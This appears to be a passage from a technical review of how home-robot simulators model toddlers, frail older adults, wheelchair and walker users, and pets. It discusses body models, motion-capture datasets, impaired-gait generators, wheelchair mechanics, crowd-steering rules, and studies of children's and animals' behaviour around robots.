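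The mixture is much closer to a toddler's shape than shrinking gets, but it still isn't quite right. A median three-month-old boy in the WHO standards is 61 cm long, with a head circumference of 40.5 cm. If he is mixed with enough of the average American man to reach 87 cm, his head comes out at 44 cm around by a rough calculation, 4 cm short of the real figure. A single number sets the mixture, so it can't match the growth of both head and legs. Heads do much of their growing in the first two years, while legs keep growing into the teens.

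Patel and colleagues also kept the directions in which adult body shapes vary, which they acknowledge is imperfect. In their model, a heavier child carries the extra weight where an adult would. Hesse and colleagues found that the main directions differ for infants, whose trunks vary in size and length, while adult trunks vary mainly at the belly.

### Anny, a model without scans

*Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* (Brégier, Fiche and colleagues, 2025) presents Anny, a body model built without child scans, which are scarce. Its bodies come from MakeHuman, whose artists sculpted 1,136 variations for different combinations of age, sex, weight, muscle and other traits. The user sets each trait between 0 and 1, and Anny blends the nearest sculpted shapes. An age setting of 0.5, for instance, mixes the child and the young adult equally. The team then adjusted how often each setting occurs until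 the resulting heights and body mass indexes matched WHO growth data.

The tests support the childhood end of the range reasonably well:

- On 400 scans of adults, Anny's average error was 2.5 mm, against 1.9 mm for SMPL-X with 300 shape numbers instead of ten.
- On three scans of children, Anny's was 2.0 mm and SMPL-X's 3.2 mm. Brégier and colleagues warn that three scans are not a proper benchmark, and they know of no public collection of child scans that could provide one.
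- They also trained the same software to reconstruct bodies from AGORA's images. Its average error on children was 99.5 mm with SMPL-X, 80.8 mm with the infant–adult mixture and 79.0 mm with Anny.

In the last test, nearly all of the gain came from having any child shape. The choice between the mixture and Anny mattered much less.

Anny's elderly bodies have less evidence behind them than its child bodies. The growth standards cover children, and Brégier and colleagues report no separate test on older people, so the elderly bodies are based mainly on what artists think old people look like. The team acknowledges that the settings encode the artists' stereotypes.

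None of the simulator developers discussed so far reports using SMIL, the AGORA mixture or Anny. Brégier and colleagues placed Anny's people in computer-made rooms, about five to a scene, but used the scenes to produce 780,000 still images for training recognition software. The technical obstacles to using Anny in a robot simulator look small, and its licence is permissive. The team can convert a body from SMPL-X's mesh to Anny's and back with an average error of 1.3 mm. Habitat's developers could store a toddler as a thirteenth body, though it would still walk like an adult.

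### Missing limbs, bent backs and wheelchairs

Age is the easiest of these gaps to close, because a child has the same body parts as an adult. A missing forearm is harder to model. Brégier and colleagues point out that all existing body models, including theirs, have four limbs. Changing a shape number can move the points of a hand but can't remove them. A developer can imitate an amputation by collapsing everything beyond the elbow to a point, but this gives only a crude outline, without the real form of the remaining limb or a prosthesis. Learning that form would take scans of people with missing limbs, and some medical scanning studies exclude them, along with people who can't stand still for a minute.

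SMPL-X has joints in its spine, so an avatar can in principle stoop, but bending those joints produces an upright adult who is leaning over. In many older people with a pronounced stoop, the vertebrae have changed shape, the person has lost height and the ribs sit closer to the pelvis. The model has little basis for representing these changes because its examples are people who were trying to stand straight.

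When an avatar sits, its hips and knees bend easily enough, but its thighs stay round instead of flattening against the seat. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years may also have thin legs, or a trunk that leans to one side. The formula covers only the body, so a developer has to model the wheelchair separately, attach it to the avatar and keep the two moving together.

### The shape a robot collides with

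In Habitat, Puig and colleagues use the avatar's skeleton to check for collisions, and the visible skin doesn't affect the physics. Other simulators often use an upright cylinder instead, which works well enough for an adult standing with their arms at their sides.

The cylinder can fail badly for a seated person. Suppose it has a radius of 30 cm and is centred on the hips, and the robot has learned to stay 20 cm away from it. Harrison and Robinette give the average American man's length from the back of the buttocks to the front of the knee as 61 cm. If his hips are about 15 cm forward of the back of his buttocks, his knees stick out 16 cm beyond the cylinder, and a robot crossing in front of him would clear them by only 4 cm. The footrests of a typical wheelchair reach farther forward than the knees, so the robot could hit them while the simulator recorded a 20 cm gap.

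A cane is easy to miss because it is only about 2 cm thick and its tip often lands ahead of the body or out to the side. Knocking it puts little force on the robot but removes the support the person was about to lean on. An upright cylinder fits a crawling child poorly because it includes empty space above the child's back and leaves out a hand that may be 40 cm or more in front of the hips, on the floor where the robot's wheels run.

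Widening the cylinder to a radius of 75 cm would cover most footrests, but the cylinder would then be 1.5 metres across and block an ordinary hallway. The robot would learn that it can never pass a wheelchair user, even where there is room.

Capsules that follow each limb are a better compromise, and they would cover the crawling child's hand. They don't help with the cane or the footrests, which have no bones for a capsule to follow. A developer has to add a thin rod for the cane and a few boxes for the footrests by hand.

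## How older adults and users of walkers and wheelchairs move

A developer could give Habitat the body of an 85-year-old woman and manually add a cane, but she would still walk like a healthy adult because Puig and colleagues took the simulator's walking cycle from AMASS, a motion-capture collection. Recordings of frail people that could replace that cycle are scarce, and slowing down a healthy walk is a poor substitute.

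### Whose walks the avatars borrow

*AMASS* (Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) combines 15 sets of motion-capture recordings that laboratories had stored in incompatible formats. It contains 11,451 motions by 346 people, about 42 hours of recordings. Three quarters of the people come from three of the sets.

Their summary table lists the number of markers, people, motions and minutes in each set, but not the people's ages or health. The few clues suggest that they were fit. One source is called Dancers, and two of the three people the team recorded for its accuracy tests were professional models. Some of the others may well have been old or unsteady, but a developer would struggle to find their clips.

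*Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets* (2025) covers 41 public datasets of walking and similar movement, with more than 995 participants. Only 121 (about 12 percent) were identifiably older adults. Most of the full-body recordings came from younger people, because clinical studies often track only the trunk and legs. Simulating a person also requires arm movement, especially if the person is holding a walker. Four datasets contain "old-style" motions, which in animation data often means that an actor was pretending to be old.

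Wheelchair users are even rarer, partly because they may have trouble getting through a motion-capture rig, according to *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024). *WheelPose* makes training images by applying other people's recorded movements to a virtual figure in a wheelchair.

### Fitting a walk to another body

To convert a recording for AMASS, software takes 12 random frames and finds the one body shape that best fits the positions of the markers on the person's skin. It then keeps that shape fixed and calculates the joint rotations for every frame, with a penalty for jerky changes. Because shape and movement are stored separately, a developer can apply the volunteer's joint rotations to a different body.

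Joint angles transfer exactly to an avatar with shorter legs, but each step covers less distance. If both legs are straight and each makes an angle *a* with the vertical as the front foot lands, the step covers 2*L* sin *a*, where *L* is leg length. At 23 degrees, legs of 90 cm give a step of 70 cm, and legs of 75 cm give 59 cm. If the shorter avatar still travels 70 cm per step, its feet slide 11 cm across the floor each time.

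Software can remove the slide by shortening the distance the avatar travels or adjusting its knees. These changes can't make the avatar less steady, because replay doesn't simulate balance. The program puts the avatar into the next pose whether or not a real body could stay upright there.

Slowing down a clip of a healthy adult walking reduces the number of steps per minute but not their length, so it may not match how a frail older person walks. Suppose the healthy adult takes 110 steps a minute, each 70 cm long, and so moves at about 1.3 metres per second. Playing the clip at about 47% of its original speed slows the avatar to 0.6 metres per second. It then takes 51 steps a minute, each still 70 cm long. A frail person moving at the same speed might take 90 steps a minute of 40 cm each.

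The slowed avatar also spends too long on one leg. In the original walk, each foot carries the whole body for roughly 0.4 seconds. In the slowed version this rises to more than 0.9 seconds, which takes better balance. A real body would start to topple sideways in that time, because gravity would still pull it down at the normal rate. Frail people instead keep both feet on the floor for more of each stride.

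Adding random noise to the joint angles doesn't make an avatar walk like an unsteady person. The noise makes the avatar tremble, but an unsteady person's errors are connected. When one foot lands too close to the other, the trunk sways, and the person takes a wide next step to regain balance.

### What unsteady walking looks like

The table gives round figures typical of clinical studies. People vary widely within each column, and the last two columns overlap because many frail people use a walker.

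| | Healthy adult | Frail older adult | Older adult with a wheeled walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 1.2–1.4 m/s | 0.4–0.8 m/s | 0.3–0.7 m/s |
| Step length | 65–75 cm | 35–50 cm | 25–45 cm |
| Variation in time from stride to stride | 1–3% | Often 4% or more | Depends on how much weight the walker takes |
| Turning right round | 2–4 steps | 5 or more steps, often over 3 seconds | Many small steps, with the walker leading |
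| After a trip | One or two long, fast steps | Several short steps, sometimes a fall | Walker may steady the person, roll away or block a sideways step |
| Width | About 50 cm, or 30 cm turned sideways | 50–60 cm | 60–70 cm |

Isaac Sim's speed ranges can reproduce the first row. The other rows need different movement, and they matter to a robot that has to predict where someone will be in two seconds. Variation from stride to stride makes that prediction less certain. It is also a warning sign for falls, because the strides of older people who later fall tend to vary about twice as much as those of older people who don't.

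A looped walking clip fails most visibly when the person turns. A healthy adult pivots on one foot and faces the other way within a couple of steps, but a frail person shuffles round in stages and may stop halfway or reach for a wall or a chair back. A robot that expects the turn to take one second could move into the space while the person is still turning.

People who use walkers also commonly stop to rest. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians with mobility aids recorded in Montreal, has separate labels for people walking with a walker and people resting with one. Many wheeled walkers have a seat, so a person may stop and sit down in the middle of a hallway.

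About half of people with Parkinson's disease experience freezing, in which their feet seem stuck to the floor while they are trying to walk. Most episodes last a few seconds, but some last more than half a minute. Common triggers include turning, starting to walk, passing through a doorway and doing two things at once. The upper body may keep moving forward while the feet stay in place, which causes many falls.

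Older adults are less able than young adults to catch themselves when they stumble. In laboratory tests that hold volunteers in a forward lean and release them without warning, young men can typically recover with one step from a lean of a little over 30 degrees, and healthy older men from about 24 degrees. Frail people are less able to recover than these older men, so a nudge from a robot could topple them.

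A walker helps with balance but also constrains how its user moves. The user of a frame without wheels lifts it, sets it down about a step ahead, leans on it, and brings one foot forward and then the other. The frame gives no support while it is in the air. A wheeled walker moves more smoothly, but it can roll ahead of someone who leans too hard. Going backwards is awkward with either type because the user has to pull the walker towards them while their weight is already shifting back.

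### Recordings of people with Parkinson's disease

*Care-PD* (Adeli, Klabučar and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest public archive of Parkinson's walking as moving three-dimensional bodies. It contains 8,477 walks, nearly 19 hours in total, by 362 people with an average age of 70. The data come from nine groups at eight clinical centres in six countries. The archive also includes healthy volunteers and people with other conditions, such as Alzheimer's disease.

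The recordings closest to home life come from two groups in Toronto. Researchers put a camera on the ceiling of a hallway in a dementia unit and another in a long-term care home, and each camera switched on when a participant walked by. The care home camera recorded 1,324 walks by 14 residents, whose average age was 81.

Adeli and colleagues turned video into moving bodies using WHAM, a program that estimates a body's shape and pose from a single camera. They tested it on 14 older adults who were also wearing motion sensors. Measures such as speed and step width agreed well, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94, but the joints were 39 mm out of place on average. That error is small enough to capture the rhythm of a walk, but it is larger than the gap between a shuffling foot and the floor.

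They then tried two existing programs that had learned mostly from the movements of healthy people. MotionAGFormer works out the depth of a person's joints from their flat positions, as in a photograph. MoMask compresses a movement and reconstructs it. The table shows each program's average joint error on Parkinson's and other clinical walks. It also shows how well a simple classifier used the program's internal features to grade the severity of each walk from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms and would be 100 for perfect grading.

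| Training | MotionAGFormer error | MoMask error | MotionAGFormer F1 | MoMask F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General movement only | 60.7 mm | 22.5 mm | 48.1 | 41.4 |
| Then 7,971 healthy walks | 29.8 mm | 22.3 mm | 50.1 | 40.6 |
| Then CARE-PD instead | 7.5 mm | 8.7 mm | 65.1 | 62.7 |
| CARE-PD alone | 9.0 mm | 9.6 mm | 62.3 | 59.8 |

Retraining on healthy walks helps separate the effect of more walking data from the effect of impaired walking data. It cut MotionAGFormer's joint error by about half, so much of the original error came from walking in general. But it barely improved the grading and hardly helped MoMask. Before retraining, the classifier built on MotionAGFormer gave too many walks a grade of 0 and did badly on the severe ones.

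The improvement from CARE-PD is real, but it would probably be smaller in a new home. The programs were tested on people they hadn't seen, but those people came from the same nine groups and were recorded with the same cameras and conversion software. A robot entering a new home faces something more like a separate set of tests, in which classifiers learned from one group and then graded another. Their F1 scores usually fell by 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

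CARE-PD's greatest weakness for a simulator is that, to get clean stretches of walking, Adeli and colleagues cut turns and stops from the video recordings, which are the moments when a robot needs to wait. The archive does include motion capture from Leuven in which researchers provoked freezing by asking people to turn or do a second task while walking. The team also withheld each person's body shape for privacy, so a developer would have to apply the recorded walks to other bodies. The licence covers only non-commercial research.

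Walkers are missing too, because SMPL bodies don't include them. In *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion* (Caiola and Weitz, 2026), a rater working on the study graded walks by watching only the bodies. Grade 3 means that the person uses a walking aid, but the rater couldn't see the aids and gave all of those walks a 2. The archive has only 44 labelled grade 3 walks, from seven people.

### Generating impaired walks

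With so few recordings, several teams have tried to generate more. In *GAITGen*, Adeli, Mehraban and colleagues (2025) argue that software shouldn't treat impairment as a style added to a healthy walk, because impairment changes speed, distance and whether the person stops mid-stride. Their generator learns separate codes for the movement and the impairment in each recording. It can then combine a mildly affected person's movement with a severely affected person's impairment, which gives more variety among severe cases.

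Of the generators described here, GAITGen has the strongest evidence of realism. When Adeli and colleagues asked Parkinson's specialists to tell real walks from generated ones, the specialists did little better than chance. The severity they saw also matched the severity the team had requested. Adding generated walks to the training data raised a severity classifier's F1 score from 0.66 to 0.74. But the generator learned from 30 people walking in straight segments, so these results don't show whether it can produce realistic turns.

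A team at Kingston University in London built two generators that cover other impairments. In *PGcGAN* (2026), Chandrasekaran, Francik and colleagues trained one network to produce walks and another to distinguish them from real ones. In *LLM-Conditioned Synthesis of Pathological Gaits via Structured Gait-Language Representations* (2026), Chandrasekaran, Kachole and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to turn a description of an impairment into a walk. The team mainly tested whether the generated walks helped classifiers identify the impairment. The best classifier improved from 91.9 to 92.6 percent in the first project and from 91.1 to 92.8 percent in the second, where another classifier got worse. The team left expert review and biomechanical checks of the second generator to future work.

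The recorded walks behind both generators were probably acted. They come from a dataset by Kooksung Jun in which the same ten people perform a normal walk and five impaired ones, 120 times each. Jun's *Azure Kinect 3D skeleton and foot pressure data for pathological gaits* describes a sister dataset, for which 12 healthy people imitated the same impairments under supervision. According to *Remote Pathological Gait Classification System* (2021), most public datasets of impaired walking recorded healthy people simulating it, because privacy and ethical concerns often keep patients' data from being shared. Participants in the tests for *GenGait* (2026) also imitated seven abnormal walks, including a "geriatric" one with short, slow steps and feet wide apart.

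An actor can copy a limp but still has a healthy person's reactions. If the actor trips, the recording will show a quick recovery step that the patient being imitated couldn't have made. A classifier trained on such recordings can't reveal this difference between acted and real limps, because its training data contains only acted ones.

Caiola and Weitz found another reason not to trust classifiers to measure realism. Their system, which graded the severity of gait impairment in CARE-PD, relied heavily on speed. When they compared walks of equal speed, it could tell grade 0 from grade 1 no better than chance. They also filmed five healthy volunteers pushing an office chair as if it were a walker, and the system gave these walks an average grade of almost 3. A generator could therefore score well on a classifier like this one by producing the slowed-down healthy walk described above.

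More data could make severity grading worse. Adding walks from 120 people at both normal and hurried speeds raised the score of one part of the system slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, but adding only the normal-speed walks lowered it to 0.35. These scores don't measure the effect on a robot's policy, but they are a reason not to fill an avatar library with whatever recordings are easiest to get.

*KinTwin* (2025) is closer to what a robot simulator needs, because it uses physics. Its software learns to reproduce recorded movements by controlling a simulated body through joint forces or muscles. Unlike a body in a replayed clip, this one can lose its balance. The software learned from 32 hours of recordings of 426 people. Many of them had had a stroke or an amputation, and some used a cane, crutch or walker. Reproducing a patient's recorded walk is still easier than reacting to a robot's nudge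 as that patient would.

### How a wheelchair moves

Walking data is of little use for a wheelchair, but simple mechanics describes much of its movement. Let *v*L and *v*R be the speeds of the left and right drive wheels, and *b* the distance between them. At the midpoint of the axle:

- forward speed = (*v*L + *v*R) / 2
- turning rate = (*v*R − *v*L) / *b*
- sideways speed = 0

The big difference from walking is that a wheelchair user can't step sideways. To move over, they have to turn, roll forward and turn back. At an angle of 15 degrees, moving 20 cm to the side takes 77 cm of rolling. In a hallway 91 cm wide, a chair 66 cm wide and 107 cm long can turn only about 15 degrees before its corners touch the walls.

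A wheelchair spins on the spot when its wheels turn at equal speeds in opposite directions, but its front end needs room to swing. On a manual chair the big wheels are near the back, so the footrests may be 75 cm ahead of the axle. A turn of 30 degrees swings them about 37 cm sideways, into anything next to the user's feet. American accessibility standards specify a circle 152 cm across for a full turn. Few home hallways are that wide, so a user who meets an obstacle often has to reverse all the way out, with a poor view of what is behind them.

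A manual wheelchair keeps rolling between pushes. On a smooth floor, rolling resistance might slow it by 0.15 metres per second each second. A chair moving at 0.8 metres per second would coast about 2.1 metres (0.8² / (2 × 0.15)) unless the user grips the rims. Carpet shortens this distance a lot. A robot that interprets still hands as a sign that the person is stopping will be wrong for much of every trip.

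A powered chair stops quickly when the user lets go of the joystick, because the motors brake. But the chair alone can weigh more than 100 kg, and many can go faster than 2 metres per second. Powered chairs with drive wheels in the middle turn in less space, but both the front and the back swing out. When any chair with small swivelling wheels changes from forward to reverse, those wheels flip round and can push it a few centimetres off line.

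Sometimes another person pushes the wheelchair. *PMMA* has labels for a person alone in a wheelchair, someone pushing an occupied wheelchair and someone pushing an empty one. Together, an occupied wheelchair and the person pushing it are nearly two metres long, and the person pushing may not be able to see the footrests.

### Meeting at a doorway

Suppose a robot 50 cm wide is coming down a 91 cm wide hallway while a woman using a 63 cm wide walker comes through the doorway at the far end. The 76 cm door leaves an opening of about 71 cm, so she has about 4 cm to spare on each side.

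A healthy adult could easily get past the robot by turning sideways. They would take up about 30 cm and the robot 50 cm, leaving about 11 cm of the hallway free. They could also step back into the room. The woman takes up 63 cm, so she and the robot together need 113 cm, which is 22 cm more than the hallway's width, and one of them has to back up.

Under reciprocal avoidance, the robot makes only half of the smallest change in velocity that would prevent a collision. In an open room, this can work even if the other person does nothing to avoid the robot. The robot recalculates many times a second and makes half of the remaining change each time, so it gets around her, but later and closer than it should. The hallway has no room to the side, so the robot slows down and stops, and the woman stops too. With neither moving, the program predicts no collision and the rule requires no further change.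 The robot stays where it is because the woman can't step aside to let it pass.

If there is an open room two metres behind the robot, the robot should do all of the yielding, because it can reverse out of her way in four seconds at half a metre per second. She might need 15 seconds to back up the same distance through an opening with 4 cm of clearance on each side, and she is most likely to fall backwards.

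A robot can learn to give way in simulation. Puig and colleagues saw their trained robot back away from a door to let an avatar through. The avatar didn't step aside, and the robot earned points for backing away. A healthy-looking avatar that doesn't give way is more useful for this training than a lifelike older one that does.

Once the robot has backed up, it has to wait for her to walk the two metres after the doorway. A healthy adult covers that distance in about a second and a half. At 0.45 metres per second, she needs more than four seconds, and if she freezes on the threshold she may need fifteen. A slow walker needs a shorter separation distance (the gap at which a robot must start to stop) but a longer wait. If the robot learned that people clear a doorway in two seconds, it may set off again while she is still in the way.

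The opposite timing error can occur with a manual wheelchair. A 66 cm chair leaves 2.5 cm on each side of the opening, too little room for hands on the rims, so many users give one hard push, pull their hands in and coast through. For about a second, the chair rolls towards the robot and its user can't easily stop it.

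## How toddlers and pets move

Toddlers and pets often move around without a plan such as getting to the kitchen. Someone using a walker moves differently from a healthy adult but usually has the same kind of plan. To simulate a toddler or pet, a developer therefore needs a different rule for where the avatar goes, as well as a new body and a new way of moving.

### The rules that steer most avatars

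Habitat's avatars follow the shortest route to their destination. To make avatars also react to each other or to the robot, developers usually add either social forces or reciprocal avoidance. Menge, a crowd simulator that two robot simulators build on, offers both, according to Kaur and colleagues.

Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), treat a person's motives as if they were forces. In simplified notation:

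acceleration = (*v*₀*e* − *v*)/*τ* + *P* + *B* + *A* + noise

- *e* is the direction of the next corner on the shortest route, and *v*₀ is the speed at which the person would like to walk. It averaged 1.34 metres per second in their simulations.
- *v* is the current velocity, and *τ* sets how quickly the person returns to the desired one. Helbing and Molnár used half a second.
- *P* pushes the person away from other people. For someone standing still *d* metres away, it is 7e^(−*d*/0.3) metres per second squared. That is 1.3 at half a metre and almost nothing at two metres.
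- *B* pushes the person away from walls.
- *A* pulls the person toward attractions, such as friends or a street artist.
- The noise represents random departures from the usual behaviour.

Helbing and Molnár ran their model without the attraction and noise terms. They also chose its parameter values for walkways 10 metres wide, and those values work badly in a home. If an avatar turns sideways in a 91 cm hallway and stands with its centre 20 cm from one wall, the walls push it back toward the middle at about 17 metres per second squared. A stationary robot can push it toward the wall at 7 metres per second squared at most, so the avatar can't squeeze past.

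Reciprocal avoidance uses velocities instead of forces. Let *u* be the smallest change in the two parties' relative velocity that would prevent a collision within the next few seconds, and *n* the direction of that change. Each party then picks the velocity closest to the one it wants, provided that

(new velocity − current velocity − *u*/2) · *n* ≥ 0

In words, each has to make at least half of the necessary change.

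Together, the planned route and these rules assume several things about a person:

- They have a destination and take the shortest way there.
- They move smoothly, so their current velocity is a good guide to the next few seconds.
- They know where the robot is.
- They prefer to keep their distance and will make way.
- They stay upright on a flat floor.

*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) criticises crowd simulators for assuming that everyone knows the state of all their neighbours. But it also explains why robot designers want people to cooperate. Early museum robots treated visitors as unresponsive obstacles. This worked for avoiding collisions, but such robots tend to block people's way. A robot that allows for everything a person might do may find no safe path and freeze. One remedy is to have it assume that people will make room.

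That expectation is reasonable in a railway station, but not with a toddler. Stopping may even be the right response when a toddler is nearby, unless the robot is also blocking someone else's way, such as a grandparent's.

Helbing and Molnár meant their social force model for familiar situations, in which people react almost automatically because they have learned what works. For new situations, they recommended models of how people make decisions. Meeting a humanoid robot carrying laundry is new for most two-year-olds, so the social force model was not meant to predict how they would react.

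### Short, winding walks

Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, observed infants during free play instead of coaxing them along a straight path. Infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, reports that they covered 701 metres an hour and were moving for about 32 percent of the time. These figures imply steps of about 30 cm, a speed of 0.6 metres per second while moving, and a fall for every 70 seconds of movement.

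A toddler who falls stops and drops to the floor almost at once, which matters for a robot following close behind. Habitat's avatars never fall. HomeLoop does simulate a fall, but as an emergency. Toddlers fall about once every three and a half minutes, so a robot that treated each fall as an emergency would raise too many alarms.

*Development (of Walking)* (Adolph, Hoch and Cole, 2018) reports that 30 to 50 percent of toddlers' walks last only one to three steps. About 73 percent of paths curve, and 82 percent of walks include backward or sideways steps. Only about 40 percent of walks go to a destination. In most of the others, the child steps on the spot or stops in the middle of the room, out of reach of anything of interest.

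A child who takes two steps a second finishes a three-step walk in a second and a half, so a robot that predicts she will keep going for two seconds will be wrong about many walks. Waiting to see whether the walk will be a long one doesn't help much, since infants who have taken fifty steps seem about as likely to stop as those who have taken five.

*Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) notes that infants' steps become more consistent with practice but their paths remain varied. Experience doesn't make those paths much more like an adult's. Infants also wander when nothing is in the way.

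Researchers disagree about how aimless toddlers' movement is. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress From Sitting* found that infants directed more of their behaviour at particular targets as their locomotion developed. But Hoch, O'Grady and Adolph (2018), in *It's the Journey, Not the Destination*, found that 15-month-olds in a room without toys moved just as much as others in a room full of them, even though most walks in the second room involved toys. A toddler may start walking and only then notice something worth grabbing, which is almost as hard for a robot to predict as walking with no goal at all.

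The kind of toy affects how much toddlers move. Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues (2024), in *Variations in Infants’ Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion*, found that 12- to 22-month-olds moved more with balls and toy strollers than with shape sorters and xylophones. With the shape sorters and xylophones, they moved even less when a caregiver joined in. Some children take dozens of steps an hour and others several thousand, but each child is fairly consistent from one hour to the next at home. A robot that lives with one toddler could therefore learn how active she is, even if the average for toddlers is a poor guide.

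These studies are good evidence against the shortest-path assumption, but they cover children under two, mostly in laboratory playrooms. Three-year-olds run faster and play chase. The playrooms also had no robot, so the studies can't show how often a toddler would walk up to one.

Ossmy and colleagues recorded 90 infants in a 6-by-9-metre playroom and marked the position of each step, which is the kind of data a simulator needs. They used some of the paths to train simulated soccer robots to walk. Over 1,000 matches against each opponent, the team trained on infants' paths consistently beat teams trained on straight lines, circles and squares.

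This shows that varied practice can make a robot walk better, but not that it makes a robot safer around infants. The team also cut the infants' pauses to two seconds, because the soccer robots learned nothing more from longer ones. A home robot would need the long pauses, since it has to find a way around a child who stays in one place.

### On the floor, on the furniture and behind it

Infants spend much of the day below an adult's waist. In *Natural Statistics of Infants' Everyday Motor Experiences Relate to Sitting and Walking*, Franchak, Rousey and Wang (2026) put motion sensors in infants' leggings and recorded them at home for an average of six hours a day. Infants aged 11 to 14 months sat for 45 percent of their waking time, including time in high chairs and on laps. They were upright for 26 percent, on their stomachs or crawling for 10 percent, and on their backs or sides for 10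 percent. Adults carried them for 7 percent.

The children also changed position often. About 87 percent of the periods in one position lasted less than a minute, though a few lasted more than 25 minutes. A robot can't assume that a child sitting by the sofa will still be there when it returns with the next load of laundry.

Neither steering rule suits a child who sits and plays. Under the social force model, the robot repels an avatar even when it has reached its destination and is sitting on the floor. With Helbing and Molnár's values, a robot half a metre away slides the avatar along at about 0.7 metres per second. Reciprocal avoidance has a similar effect because the avatar does half of the avoiding. Unless the developer freezes the avatar, the robot will learn that seated children slide out of its way.

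Crawling needs its own animation. *Impact of a three-week full leg cast immobilization on infant crawling kinetics* describes the usual pattern, in which the infant moves one hand, the opposite knee, the other hand and then the other knee. *Kinematic and Gait Similarities between Crawling Human Infants and Other Quadruped Mammals* found that infants get faster with practice, so a crawler isn't always slow. According to Adolph and colleagues, crawling infants see mainly the floor in front of their hands, so they may not notice a robot approaching.

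Toddlers also do things that a route across the floor can't represent, such as grabbing a leg or the laundry basket, or climbing onto chairs and jumping off. Both rules treat contact as a failure, but a toddler may want contact. The attraction term in the social force model could draw a simulated child toward the robot, but it couldn't make her hold on. Once she has hold of a leg, it is dangerous for the robot to drive away.

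Shortest routes are poor at simulating hiding because they seldom end behind a sofa. Suppose the robot's camera is 1.6 metres above the floor and two metres from a sofa back that is 85 cm high. If a two-year-old sits within 80 cm of the far side, with her head about 54 cm above the floor, the camera can't see her, and she can come round the end of the sofa without warning. Adults hide behind sofas much less often, and a standing adult's head would show above the back.

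### Children who blocked a robot in a shopping mall

The best evidence that modelling children can help a robot comes from work by Dražen Brščić and colleagues (2015), described in IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. They sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping complex in Osaka. If someone stood in its way, it politely asked them to move, and if they didn't, it went in the opposite direction. Some children repeatedly blocked it, and some also kicked and punched it. A couple of times, a child hit its head with a bottle.

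The team found that the abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. Their statistical model estimated the risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how many people were around, and whether those people were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. The robot combined this model with a simulator of pedestrian movement to predict abuse. When the risk was high, it headed for a taller person or a more crowded area. This reduced the abuse in the real mall.

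The escape plan would work much less well in a home. There is no crowd to head for, and the only adult may be in the shower. The robot may be at the closed end of a hallway. If it gets away, a toddler may think it is playing chase. The height threshold would cause trouble too. An average American woman sitting in a wheelchair is a little under 1.4 metres tall, so the robot would count her as a child and look for someone taller.

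The motives of the children in the mall also differ from a toddler's. In interviews, 74 percent of the children who had mistreated the robot called it human-like, and half believed they were causing it stress or pain, so a protest from the robot might not stop such children. A toddler who hugs a robot's leg means no harm, but she could be in more danger than the children in the mall if the robot loses its balance. The mall study is still useful for home simulators because it shows that children's behaviour toward a robot can follow patterns that a model can capture, even when that behaviour breaks the rules for pedestrians.

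### Dogs and cats

Pets range from almost motionless to faster than any person in the house. The table gives rough figures, with a two-year-old for comparison. The animals' top speeds are for open ground, and they move much more slowly indoors because of furniture and slippery floors.

| | Weight | Height | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3–6 kg | About 25 cm at the shoulder | About 13 m/s |
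| Dachshund | 7–15 kg | About 20 cm at the shoulder | 5–7 m/s |
| Labrador | 25–36 kg | 55–62 cm at the shoulder | About 10 m/s |
| Two-year-old child | About 12 kg | 87 cm standing | About 2 m/s |

Even at 5 metres per second, twice the top speed of Habitat's avatars, a cat crosses a four-metre room in less than a second. That speed gives the robot less time to stop. A heavy dog running into the robot could also knock it over.

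Dogs and cats sleep for much of the day, often in a doorway, at the top of the stairs or on a warm patch of hallway floor. A robot can treat a sleeping dog as a fixed obstacle only until it gets up, and stepping over the dog is risky because it may get up at that moment. An old or deaf dog may not wake until the robot touches it, and a startled dog may bite.

Pets' reactions to machines vary too much to simulate with one rule. Enikő Kubinyi and colleagues (2004) introduced 40 pet dogs to one of four partners: a remote-controlled car, Sony's robot dog AIBO, an AIBO in a furry cover that smelled of puppy, or a real puppy. Each dog met its partner once in an empty arena and once while eating. The furry AIBO provoked stronger responses than the car, and the dogs' age and the presence of food both affected how they behaved. So a simulated dog should probably react differently when the robot passes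 its food bowl. But the meetings were brief and the machines were small. A dog that has lived with a humanoid for six months may ignore it, or may have learned to take laundry from the basket it carries.

In *Cat Royale*, a 2023 project by the artists' group Blast Theory, three cats spent six hours a day for 12 days in a purpose-built space where a robot arm offered them toys under constant human supervision. The project shows that cats may seek out a moving machine to play with it, but the arm was fixed in place, and three cats can't represent all cats. Most of what people know about pets and robot vacuums comes from owners' stories and videos, which show cats riding the machines, dogs attacking them, and both running away. They are good evidence that all of these reactions occur, but not of how often, because owners are less likely to post videos of pets ignoring the machines.

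Cats and small dogs also walk between people's legs, sometimes rubbing against them. This is a particular problem for a walking humanoid. In the half second it takes to swing a foot forward, a cat walking at 1 metre per second moves 50 cm and can end up where the foot is about to land.

Reciprocal avoidance usually treats each party as a disc, so it can't properly represent a cat between a robot's feet. The cat is inside the robot's disc, and the program treats the two as having already collided. The standard code then chooses the velocities that separate them fastest, but it is usually safer for the robot to keep both feet on the floor and wait. The discs also have no height, so the rule can't represent a cat jumping down from a bookcase.

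### Bodies for simulated animals

A developer who wants to simulate a pet can start with SMAL, an animal body model that Silvia Zuffi and colleagues published in 2017. It works much like the human models. The team built it from scans of 41 toy figurines because live animals won't hold still in a scanner. Only one figurine was a domestic cat and two were dogs, while 20 were lions, tigers or cheetahs. The others included zebras, cows and hippos.

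The figurines gave SMAL a plausible four-legged body, but only two of them were dogs, which is too few to capture how a dachshund differs from a Great Dane. Later dog models added adjustments such as leg length and learned from photographs of many breeds. They are a better starting point for a home simulator, though they still don't supply any movement.

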